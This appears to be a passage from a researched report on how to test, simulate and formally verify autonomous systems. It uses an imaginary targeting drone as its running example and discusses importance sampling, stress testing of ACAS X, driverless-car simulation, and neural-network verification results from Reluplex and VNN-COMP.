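*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about military systems. It argues that there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and actions to test even a representative sample. Traditional designed experiments cannot guarantee adequate coverage because the system's responses are too complex and irregular. Random sampling fails because nobody is likely to know how often each combination will occur, "even in the absence of an adversary".

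They make an exception for simple systems. Anti-lock brakes, for instance, compare an easily understood sensor reading with a threshold, and traditional tests work well for them. For more complex systems, they recommend searching efficiently for problem areas and recording how the system reaches its decisions. If the drone flies past a truck, it may have recognised the truck correctly or failed to notice it in a shadow. Only correct recognition suggests that it would also fly past a truck in full sun. Sparrow and colleagues add that an efficient search may not be enough.

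### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Even a complete list of scenarios would not by itself give a failure rate. Suppose the team runs 20 concrete tests of each of five logical scenarios, and the drone fails 16 of the 100 tests, a pass rate of 84%. The last two columns show the share of flights on each of two fronts that would involve each scenario.

| Scenario | Failures in 20 tests | Share of flights, quiet front | Share of flights, contested front |
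|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher in the open | 0 | 70% | 20% |
| Launcher among trees | 1 | 20% | 30% |
| Launcher beside farm traffic | 2 | 8% | 30% |
| Launcher under a net | 5 | 1.5% | 15% |
| Launcher beside a decoy | 8 | 0.5% | 5% |

Multiplying each scenario's failure rate by its share of flights and adding the results gives an estimated overall failure rate of 2.4% on the quiet front and 10.3% on the contested one. The unweighted figure of 16% applies to neither front, because it would be correct only if each scenario made up a fifth of all flights.

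The weighted estimates are also uncertain. After twenty tests in the open without a failure, the failure rate there could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence), which would add nearly 10 percentage points to the overall failure rate on the quiet front. To estimate the overall rate accurately, the team should run many tests of the most common scenario, even though it is the least likely to reveal anything new.

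Within each logical scenario, the concrete tests must also be representative of conditions in use. If a search program picked the hardest arrangements of nets, the 5 failures in 20 tests overstate how often the drone fails on launchers under nets. Statisticians can correct for this if they know how the program's arrangements differ from those found in use. They make the same kind of correction when estimating rare failures in simulation.

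The guidebook's advice makes raw pass rates harder to interpret. It recommends running large batches of cheap tests first, to find where a system begins to fail, and reserving expensive tests for the most informative conditions. Tests that a system is already known to pass or fail add little. This is a sensible way to spend a budget, but a team that followed it well might end up with a set of expensive tests that its drone passes about half the time, whether the drone is good or bad.

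Zhao and colleagues conclude that covering every item on a list leaves the remaining risk unknown, so it gives testers no sound rule for when to stop. They suggest estimating the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from actual use, and stopping when that probability is acceptably low. Developers of a driverless car can use traffic records to estimate how often different scenarios occur. For the drone, an army would have to guess how the enemy will hide its launchers next year.

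### Which approach finds more faults

Scenario testing can be defended as mainly a way to find faults, and Zhao and colleagues show that whether it does so more efficiently than waiting for them to appear depends on where the fault is. In their model, adapted from software testing, a program has one fault, which is completely repaired once found. If the fault causes a share q of uses to fail, it remains after t random tests with probability (1 − q)^t. If testers instead divide their tests among chosen scenarios, the probability that it remains depends on how many tests they run in scenarios where the fault occurs.

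The table applies this model to two possible faults in the drone. The team makes either 100 flights drawn at random from the operational profile or ten flights in each of ten scenarios. In both cases, one of the ten scenarios contains the fault.

| Where the fault occurs | Share of flights | Failure rate there | Found by random flights | Found by scenario tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher under tarpaulins | 1% | 20% | 18% | 89% |
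| Launcher on open farmland | 70% | 2% | 76% | 18% |

Scenario testing is much better at finding the tarpaulin fault, because it uses a tenth of the flights to test a condition that makes up only a hundredth of ordinary use. It is much worse at finding the farmland fault, which causes seven times as many failures overall. A team could therefore repair many rare faults and still improve the drone less than a team that repaired one common fault.

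Chosen scenarios become more useful in war, compared with random ones, because tarpaulins may appear on more than 1% of flights once the enemy notices the weakness. With 100 test flights, it is probably best to draw some at random from the expected profile to catch common faults and reserve the others for conditions that an enemy could easily create.

### Catalogues that grow with experience

The efficiency of combinatorial testing is a stronger reason to use it when every factor is known. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* reports NIST's claim that the method found as many faults as exhaustive testing in several studies, with 20 to 700 times fewer tests. An army would have good reason to use combinatorial testing for the drone's arming logic, which reads a few switches and numbers.

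A catalogue also preserves what testers have learned. After school buses exposed a fault in Waymo's cars, engineers could add stopped buses to the tests for every later release, varying the lights, lanes and pedestrians. Random driving might not produce those encounters again for some time. ISO 21448 includes monitoring in the field for this purpose, and engineers following ISO 34502 vary the properties of known hazardous scenarios to look for similar unknown ones. An army that updates its drones every month could rerun thousands of such scenarios in simulation before each release, but would have time for only a few dozen live flights.

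This answers part of the objection about missing factors, because each incident can add a new factor to the list. If the flight logs are a random sample of current use, the Good–Turing estimate also indicates how often the drone still meets a kind of condition that isn't listed. But varying a known scenario produces new combinations of familiar factors, not a new factor such as a crane truck. Developers may also tune the software to a catalogue they know well, as KataGo's developers did with known attacks, so testers need to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly.

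The catalogue also grows only when someone notices an incident, and an attack on the wrong truck behind enemy lines may go unnoticed. A military catalogue built from combat records would therefore probably gain many scenarios about lost drones and few about civilian vehicles.

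## Estimating rare failures in simulation

In a simulator, the team knows what every vehicle is, so it can detect every attack on the wrong one. The team can also run the drone's software millions of times without losing a drone. But how far the results apply to a real battlefield depends on the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the real system and its surroundings.

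### The cost of random simulation

The simplest method is to draw the conditions of each run at random from the operational profile and divide the number of failures by the number of runs. If the failure rate is p, then n runs produce about np failures. As with road deaths, the relative error shrinks with the square root of the count, and is typically about

1 / √(np)

To bring the error down to 10%, the team needs about 100 failures, which takes 100 million runs at a failure rate of one in a million. The estimate will then be within 10% of the simulated drone's true failure rate about two times in three. Raising that to 95% of the time takes about 384 million runs. A team that wants only an upper limit of one in a million needs 3 million runs with no failures.

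*Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives the general rule that the number of runs needed for a fixed precision grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of the failure. If each run takes a minute, a thousand processors need 69 days for 100 million runs. An army that updates its drones every month would release two updates before those runs finished.

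### Importance sampling

Importance sampling saves most of this work by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for the difference. Suppose the drone meets a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipes on 1 flight in 10,000. The pipes look like launch tubes, and the drone attacks such a truck 1 time in 100. If it attacks no other wrong targets, it makes a wrong attack on 1 flight in a million.

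The team now puts a pipe truck into 1 run in 10. This makes pipe trucks a thousand times more common in the simulator than in the countryside, so the team counts each failure involving one as 1/1,000 of a failure.

| | Random simulation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a pipe truck | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Failures when there is a pipe truck | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures over all runs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
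| Weight of each failure | 1 | 1/1,000 |
| Runs needed for 100 failures | 100 million | 100,000 |

After 100,000 runs, the team has about 100 failures, whose weights add up to 0.1. Dividing 0.1 by 100,000 gives an estimated failure rate of one in a million. This estimate is as precise as the earlier one but takes a thousandth as many runs, so the thousand processors finish in less than two hours.

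The general formula for the weight of a run in conditions x is

w(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of those conditions in real use, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

The team can also reuse the same runs when the profile changes. If pipe trucks appear on 1 flight in 100 during the planting season, the weight rises to 1/10 and the estimated failure rate to 1 in 10,000. But an error in the assumed frequency also makes the estimate wrong. If the team believes that pipe trucks appear on 1 flight in 10,000 and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low.

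The method also depends on knowing roughly which conditions cause failures. Suppose the drone also attacks a wrong target on one in a million ordinary flights, for a reason nobody has guessed. The true rate is then about two in a million. Of the team's 100,000 runs, 90,000 have no pipe truck, and there is a 91% chance that none of those fails. If none does, the team will report one in a million, half the true rate, and the calculated margin of error will not reflect the missed failures. If one ordinary run does fail, it has a weight of 1.11, compared with 1/1,000 for a run with a pipe truck, and the estimate jumps to about twelve in a million.

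Adaptive methods search for the dangerous conditions automatically. In the cross-entropy method, a program runs a batch of simulations, shifts its sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure, and repeats this until failures are common. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling*, estimates become less stable when failures occur under several separate sets of conditions, as in the example above. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) presents a method for this case that gave accurate estimates of failure probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 in numerical examples. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) describes another approach, which uses a fast approximation of a slow simulator to decide which conditions to simulate in full.

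### Searching for the likeliest failure

If a team mainly wants to know how a system can fail, it can drop the weights and search for failures directly. In adaptive stress testing, a search algorithm looks for the most likely course of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because some failures are always possible. For example, an oncoming driver can swerve too late for any car to avoid the crash.

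Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns airline pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined failure as a near collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The algorithm controlled the random choices that determined how the simulated pilots flew. It received a reward for a near collision. If a run ended without one, it received a penalty that grew with the distance between the aircraft. It also received a penalty at each step for unlikely manoeuvres. Over thousands of runs, it learned which manoeuvres led to near collisions without being too unlikely.

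The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, while random simulation with the same computing time found none. In many of the 18, several things went wrong together. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the first instruction, so the pilot's aircraft was below the other one when it began to climb.

Among 100 encounters between three aircraft, the search found 25 near collisions. In some, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then instructions to keep the same climb rate, so they converged without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

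The algorithm chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause collisions, so the figure of 18 in 100 is not a collision rate. Lee and colleagues point out that when a search finds no failure, there may be none or the algorithm may have missed it, so the other 82 encounters cannot be counted as successes.

Separate studies estimated how often ACAS X fails by simulating large sets of encounters. Lee and colleagues quote the results for a later prototype and for TCAS, the system ACAS X was meant to replace.

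| Encounters simulated | Near collisions per 10,000, TCAS | Near collisions per 10,000, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.2 million | 4.4 | 3.6 | 17% |
| 6.0 million | 2.2 | 1.7 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |

ACAS X did better in every set of encounters, which is good evidence that it is the safer system. But its failure rate was more than a hundred times higher in one set than in another. With so many runs, almost all of that difference must come from the choice of encounters rather than from chance. A simulated failure rate, like a tested one, therefore holds for only one profile.

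Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which one system failed and the other didn't. In searches of 2,700 encounters for each kind of failure, they found 10 in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS failed. The drone's developers could use this technique after each monthly update to look for trucks that the new version attacks and the old one ignores.

### Traffic trained to cause crashes

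Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined a learned search with importance sampling weights so that they could still estimate the crash rate from simulated crashes. They trained the traffic around a driverless car. The other vehicles behave normally most of the time, but at selected moments one makes a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, with a known probability. To weight each run, they divided the normal probability of every manoeuvre by its simulated probability and multiplied the ratios together.

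Training such traffic is difficult because almost no moments in ordinary driving affect whether a crash happens. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the rest. In a basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

In normal simulated traffic, the car crashed about once in 6 million of these drives. In the trained traffic, it crashed about once in 300. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million drives in normal traffic and an average of 91,000 in the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. For 25-kilometre journeys, the reduction was smaller, about 940 times.

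The team then put a real car on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to reach the same precision, compared with more than 20 million in normal traffic. These reductions, each more than 100,000-fold, were the largest in the study.

Feng and colleagues checked their method by simulating 234 million drives in normal traffic. The weighted results matched these drives on crash rate, crash type and severity. This is convincing evidence that the weights work, but both sets of results came from a simulator. Feng and colleagues built the normal traffic from recordings of real driving and assumed it represented real roads, but they did not compare their estimates with real crash rates. They also mainly varied the road layout and the other vehicles, and left out factors such as weather. The method therefore reduces the computation needed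 to get results from the simulator, but does not make the simulator more accurate.

Some later work tries to make the simulated cases more realistic. Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, select cases from a very large study of ordinary driving so that the sample represents real traffic and still includes the high-risk situations. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) argues that simulators built to produce dangerous events often distort how people drive, how vehicles move and how often each event occurs. Its system, CrashSim, retrieves records of real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. An army would find it hard to copy this method because it has few reliable records of attacks on the wrong target.

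### Generated worlds

Engineers build a conventional simulator from explicit models of roads, sensors and vehicles, and can check each model separately. A newer kind of simulator, called a world model, learns from recorded video to generate what a camera would see after a given action. A military with a large archive of drone footage could in principle train a world model on it and generate as many simulated battlefield scenes as it wanted.

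In *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) object that developers would then be using one unverified learned system to judge another. A world model is reliable only for actions like those in its training data. Recordings of careful human driving contain few of the odd manoeuvres that a faulty car might make, so a model trained on them may generate a harmless outcome for a dangerous manoeuvre. Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each requiring the ones before it.

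| Level | What the developers must show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The generated video looks realistic |
| 1 | Different actions lead to appropriately different outcomes |
| 2 | The outcomes match reality within stated conditions and for a stated length of time, and the model rejects anything outside them |
| 3 | When a test fails, the developers can tell whether the fault lies in the world model or in the system under test |
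| 4 | Results in the generated world predict results in the real one |

A result would count as evidence of safety only at level 4. Oefinger and colleagues tested two driving models, Vista and Epona, at the lower levels, giving each model commands for 400 scenes. Vista produced the more realistic video by the standard measure, but it carried out the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and the 12.5% expected from guessing. On average, Vista's simulated car stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds and Epona's for 3.2 seconds, whereas the drone's search flight lasts many minutes.

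The experiment covered only two models, better ones will follow, and nobody has yet tested whether these five levels are the right ones. But it does show that realistic pictures are poor evidence that a simulator is reliable. This matters because an official watching a demonstration can judge only how realistic the pictures look.

Using a world model to look for faults is less risky but can waste effort. According to *WM-Cov* (2026), failures found in generated worlds may be duplicates, or may depend on impossible movements or roads that contradict the map. Testers must remove these before counting failures.

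The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomy recommends extensive simulation, as well as tests that combine real equipment with simulated forces. There appears to be little public evidence of how well military simulators predict the failures of weapons that use machine learning, so outsiders have to judge them largely by analogy with simulators for cars and aircraft.

### What the simulator leaves out

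Suppose the simulator gives the drone a failure rate of one in a million, but its designers left out a condition that occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, and the drone always fails in it. If u is the frequency of the missing condition and f the drone's failure rate in it, then

true rate = (1 − u) × simulated rate + u × f

With u at 1/10,000 and f at 1, the true rate is about 101 in a million, a hundred times the estimate. More runs cannot reveal this error because they all use the same simulator and share its omissions, just as a thousand flights against ten jammers amount to only ten trials. Ten billion runs would reduce the random error to 1%, but the estimate would still be about a hundred times too low.

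To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, the team would have to show either that conditions missing from the simulator are about that rare or that the drone copes with them. By the rule of three, showing that they are that rare takes 3 million real flights on which the team encounters nothing the simulator lacks. Cheap unarmed drones could make these flights, filming the countryside so that analysts could compare the footage with the simulator's contents.

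If the team films 1,000 flights and finds no conditions missing from the simulator, up to 3 flights in 1,000 could still include one, at 95% confidence. An assessor who assumes the drone would fail on every such flight could therefore claim a failure rate no lower than about 3 in 1,000, which is 3,000 times the simulated figure. If the assessor had good reason to think the drone would fail on at most a tenth of those flights, they could claim about 3 in 10,000. Both figures depend on analysts noticing what is missing. They would spot a crane truck, but probably not a kind of glare that the simulator renders slightly wrongly.

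Omissions from a simulator do much less harm when the aim is to find failures than when it is to estimate their probability. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes these two aims and calls the first falsification. If a search finds that the simulated drone attacks pipe trucks, the team can load a truck with pipes and fly the real drone over it. If the real drone also attacks, the team has found a genuine fault, even if the rest of the simulator is crude. A bound on the failure rate requires the simulator to be right about every condition that contributes much to that rate, including those in which it shows no failures.

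This makes simulation very useful to developers who can still change the design. It also gives some support to commanders who would field a weapon after limited live testing, since a long search in a good simulator will probably have removed many faults that live trials would miss. But the commanders could not quantify the faults that remain.

### Checking a simulator against live trials

To validate a simulator, a team recreates live trials in it. For the drone, testers would log the weather, the jamming and the position of every vehicle on a real flight, then enter them into the simulator. They can then check whether the simulated drone follows the same path, gives each vehicle a similar score and makes the same decision. It could follow the same path and still make a different decision, because a small difference in a score near the threshold can change the decision.

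*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. According to the review, a simulator that is harsher than reality causes false alarms, which waste engineers' time, and one that is gentler causes false confidence, because real failures never appear in it. Several of the studies found that different simulators gave different results for the same driving system, or that only some simulated failures also occurred on a physical vehicle.

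Of the 235 studies, 94% reported some kind of validation or measurement, but only 61 measured more than one of sensor data, driving decisions, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study that measures only sensor data, for example, can show that simulated camera images look right without showing that the car brakes at the same moments as it would in a real test. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that making a simulator more realistic in one respect does not establish that its test results match those of real tests.

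False alarms are easier to correct than false confidence, because each false alarm gives testers a specific case to try on the range.

The comparison is weakest in extreme conditions, partly because live trials avoid them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains that developmental flight tests of systems such as ACAS X include only a few encounters, chosen so that the aircraft always remain safely apart. These tests cannot show how real pilots behave seconds before a collision. The simulated pilots in the stress tests always obeyed an instruction exactly, after a fixed delay, and that assumption matters most in those seconds. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists human responses and rare physical events among the things that ordinary simulation does not capture.

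A simulator of the drone's battlefield has the same weakness. Testers can park empty trucks on a range and fly the drone over them with an inert warhead, but they cannot have frightened civilians drive away from a real attack or obtain the enemy's newest jammer.

Live trials are also too few to check a small probability. Suppose the team flies the real drone over pipe trucks 20 times and it attacks none of them. This result is consistent with the simulated rate of 1 in 100, but also with a rate as high as 14%. If pipe trucks appear on 1 flight in 10,000, they could add 14 failures per million flights to the overall rate instead of one.

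The calculation also shows how useful live flights can be when the team chooses their conditions. If 299 flights over pipe trucks all went well, the team could put an upper limit of one in a million on that contribution without any simulation, provided it knew how common such trucks were. A team could do this for a handful of known dangers, but not for ordinary flights.

Despite these limits, American regulators and the aviation industry relied heavily on simulation to develop ACAS X, which became the next standard for collision avoidance in 2018. They had good reasons to trust the simulated encounters, because researchers had built the main encounter model from extensive radar data covering all US airspace, and other pilots were not trying to cause a collision. Developers simulating next year's battlefield have no comparable data, and they must account for an enemy who is trying to make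 the weapon fail.

### Missing details in the live record

Validation also requires an accurate record of what happened in the live trials. Salako and Muhammad (August 2026) use "fidelity" to mean the amount of detail in such records rather than the realism of a simulator. They warn about logs that omit the type of failure, based on a calculation of how much evidence an assessor needs after a failure.

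The program studied checks a driverless car's plans, and it fails if it intervenes needlessly or lets a dangerous plan through. An assessor starts out 90% sure that the program meets a demanding target. A long run of correct decisions then makes the assessor 95% confident in a somewhat weaker claim. As long as there are no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. Then the program fails once, and the assessor asks how many more correct decisions would restore the 95% confidence.

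The number of further correct decisions an assessor needs depends on what the log contains. In one case, after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor who knows the type of failure may need about 10 trillion more, roughly a thousand times the number calculated when the type is ignored. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good program would never fail in that way, no number of correct decisions is enough.

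For example, drones that meet the standard might sometimes miss launchers but never attack trucks. An assessor who cannot rule this out has to treat one attack on a truck as proof that the drone does not meet the standard, and later successes cannot undo that proof. If the log records only "one failure", the same calculation allows for the failure having been a missed launcher, and later successes quickly restore confidence. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that fits the log and reporting the lowest confidence.

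These are worst-case results, and they depend on someone being able to tell which decisions were correct. If the checking program makes the car brake and nothing happens, braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad note that analysts then have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, often by simulation. Similarly, when the drone breaks off an attack, nobody sees what it would have hit. Testers can replay the flight in a simulator to find out, but they cannot use the answer as independent evidence that the simulator is accurate.

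## What formal proof can guarantee

Simulations and live trials can only sample the conditions a weapon might meet. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a written specification for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. For example, we can prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n without testing each one. The expression equals n × (n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even.

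The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomy describes two main ways to construct formal proofs for software. In model checking, an automated tool examines every state that a finite model of the system can reach. In theorem proving, engineers build the proof with interactive software. The guidebook lists predictable behaviour "even in complex and unforeseen situations" among the benefits, but this holds only if the proof's assumptions remain true in those situations.

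### A fence around the search area

Suppose engineers want to prove that the imaginary drone's warhead is never armed outside its search area. If A is the area and p(t) is the drone's true position at time t, the property is

for every time t: if the warhead is armed, p(t) is inside A

The software doesn't know p(t), only an estimate from the navigation system. The engineers therefore write a rule that arms the warhead only when the estimated position is inside A and at least m metres from the boundary. Let e be the largest possible navigation error, v the drone's top speed, and d the longest time the warhead can stay armed after a position reading. The drone can then never be more than e + v × d from an estimated position that was at least m metres inside, so the property holds if

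m ≥ e + v × d

A margin of 70 metres is enough if the error is at most 50 metres, the speed at most 40 metres a second and the delay at most half a second. The proof covers every flight path, but it depends on facts about the world that the code cannot guarantee.

| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The navigation error is at most 50 metres | Jamming lets the estimate drift, or an enemy transmits false satellite signals |
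| The drone flies at no more than 40 metres a second | A strong tailwind carries it faster |
| The warhead disarms in time | A switch sticks |
| The stored boundary is the one the commander chose | A tired crew enters the wrong coordinates |
| The drone runs the code that the engineers proved | An intruder alters it |

If jamming makes the position estimate drift by 1 metre a second, the first assumption fails in less than a minute. To allow for ten minutes of drift, the engineers would need a margin of 620 metres.

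The proof gives an upper limit on the chance of failure:

P(armed outside the area) ≤ P(at least one assumption is false)

Testers still have to estimate the right-hand side, but this is easier than testing the whole weapon. They can measure the navigation error on every unarmed flight, and 2,995 flights, all with errors below 50 metres, would support a claim that larger errors occur on at most 1 flight in 1,000. That claim would apply only to jammers like those in the test.

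### Isolation on an uncrewed helicopter

Engineers have proved a property that supports the last assumption in the table. The guidebook refers readers to High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and probably the strongest military success of formal verification. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The helicopter's mission software ran in separate compartments on seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers had proved that its code matches its specification. Participants reported that a hostile team that began with control of the camera's compartment could not break out of it or disrupt the flight.

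This result depends on isolation, which means software in one compartment cannot read or change another's memory except through channels the designers allowed. On the imaginary drone, isolation would prevent an intruder who had taken over the camera software from rewriting the fence. But the camera software could still send a wrong answer through a permitted channel, such as a high score for a farm truck.

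### Splitting a neural network into cases

Proofs about learned software are harder because a neural network has no short rules like the fence's. Many of them rely on a common type of unit called a ReLU. It adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each unit in the network is either on or off. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network's output is a linear function of its input, and standard methods can check whether the output ever violates a limit.

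The truck that looks like a launcher when the sun is between 31 and 33 degrees above the horizon gives a small example. Suppose a network with three units calculates the truck's score from the sun's angle s:

score = 0.6 + 0.2 × [ReLU(s − 30) − 2 × ReLU(s − 32) + ReLU(s − 34)]

The engineers want to prove that the score stays below 0.80, the level at which the drone attacks, for every sun angle from 0 to 60 degrees. Three units can be on or off in eight combinations, but these units switch on in order as the sun rises, so only four combinations are possible.

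| Sun angle | Units that are on | Score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 30 to 32 | First | 0.6 + 0.2 × (s − 30) | 1.0 |
| 32 to 34 | First and second | 0.6 + 0.2 × (34 − s) | 1.0 |
| 34 to 60 | All three | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The claim is false, and the solver can return 32 degrees as a counterexample. A set of tests at 20 random angles would miss the dangerous band about half the time. If the drone attacked only at scores above 1.05, checking the same four cases would prove the truck safe at every angle.

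### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known use of this method is on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, then explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six layers. It receives the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, along with the speeds of both aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

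Three hundred units have 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 × 10^90, far too many to check one at a time. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a solver that avoids checking most of them. The solver treats a unit's input and output as separate numbers that may at first contradict each other, and repairs the contradictions one by one. It splits a unit into an on case and an off case only after repairing it five times. It also calculates the range of each unit's input. If the input can't be negative, the unit must be on and needs no split. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

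Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some on many of the networks and some on only one, for a total of 171 checks. The solver proved the property in 130 checks, refuted it in 36 and ran out of time in 5. It proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. It also proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. For another network, it found an input that led to an unwanted change of advice when the aircraft were far apart vertically.

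Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the rule of three would have allowed a failure rate of up to 2 in a million. But the simulations covered whole encounters, including how the aircraft moved after the advice. The ten properties concern only the advice a network gives for one set of inputs, so proving them does not show that two aircraft will never collide.

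These proofs were slow, with one property taking about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks. In 2026, three competing programs each settled all 186 checks in a slightly larger set, with less than two minutes allowed per check. Each proved 139 claims and refuted 47.

### How large a network can be

Those results come from an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 programs. The best programs now calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on every unit's output, layer by layer, and split the problem into cases when the limits are too loose. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled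 3,164 of the 3,373 claims in the main track.

| Type of network | Parameters | Claims | Proved by the winner | Refuted by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Image recognition with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG16 image recognition | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |

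The largest network had about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. Difficulty also depends on the network's design and on how much its input may vary. The transformers were tiny, but they contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks do. The benchmark's designers had also removed the easiest cases, so 123 out of 200 probably understates what the winner can do with such networks.

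The traffic-sign results show that a network can do well on ordinary tests and still be made to misread signs. The three networks recognised between 82% and 96% of German road signs correctly. But for 36 of the 45 claims, the winning program found a bounded change to the pixels that made the network misread the sign, and no program proved any of the 45.

Developers can train a network to make proofs about it easier, but this may make it less accurate. Two networks from the competition were trained to sort small colour photographs into ten classes. The first, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255, classified 84% of test photographs correctly, and the verifier could prove that changes of that size would not alter its answer for 66%. The second, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove its answer stable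 for 35%.

Sampling still performed well on some problems. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations and reports that a claim holds if its search rules them out. Its author calls such verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox gave 157 correct answers and no incorrect ones on ACAS Xu, but the organisers marked two of its answers incorrect on networks that generate images. A developer looking for faults might reasonably prefer such a program, but a commander could not treat its verdicts as proof.

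### What the specification leaves out

The claims about images in the competition are typically that the network's label for a chosen picture stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a set limit. For the transformers, each of a picture's 3,072 colour values could change by one step out of 255. Even if each value could only go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, that would allow up to 3^3,072 different pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. The pictures would look almost identical to a person, but no test could cover them all.

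Such a proof shows that adding imperceptible noise to one photograph of a farm truck will not make the network label it a launcher, but it does not cover a photograph taken from a new angle. In another benchmark, the winner proved 93 of 100 claims that a network would still recognise an object after a slight camera movement. The benchmark's designers give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of such a movement, a distance that a drone flying at 40 metres a second covers in a quarter of a microsecond.

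Engineers cannot prove that the drone attacks only lawful targets, because they cannot define a lawful target in terms of pixels. Whether a vehicle is a lawful target depends partly on who is using it and for what. A farm truck carrying rockets under a tarpaulin may be a lawful target, while an identical truck carrying hay is not. The two could produce exactly the same image, and no calculation on that image could give the right answer for both. The engineers have to prove something narrower, and a person must judge whether it is an adequate substitute.

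Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) write in a report for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that, to conclude that a system has a desired property because it meets its requirements, an assessor must show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

One requirement in the ACAS Xu work proved faulty. It stated that "clear of conflict" must never be the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver found counterexamples on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks are designed to favour repeating their previous advice. Here the counterexamples drew attention to the faulty requirement. If a requirement is too weak, the solver proves it and produces no counterexample to alert the engineers.

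### Errors in the model of the world

Engineers can avoid defining individual images by including a model of the camera in the proof. One competition benchmark uses a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network, attached to the first, generates each image from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then check the controller for every combination of the four numbers within set ranges.

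Several programs settled all 60 claims in this benchmark, proving 59 and refuting one. But each proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training pictures included no wet taxiways, it may never produce the kind of reflection a real camera would record after rain. The verifier cannot detect this omission, just as more runs of a simulator cannot reveal a condition its designers left out.

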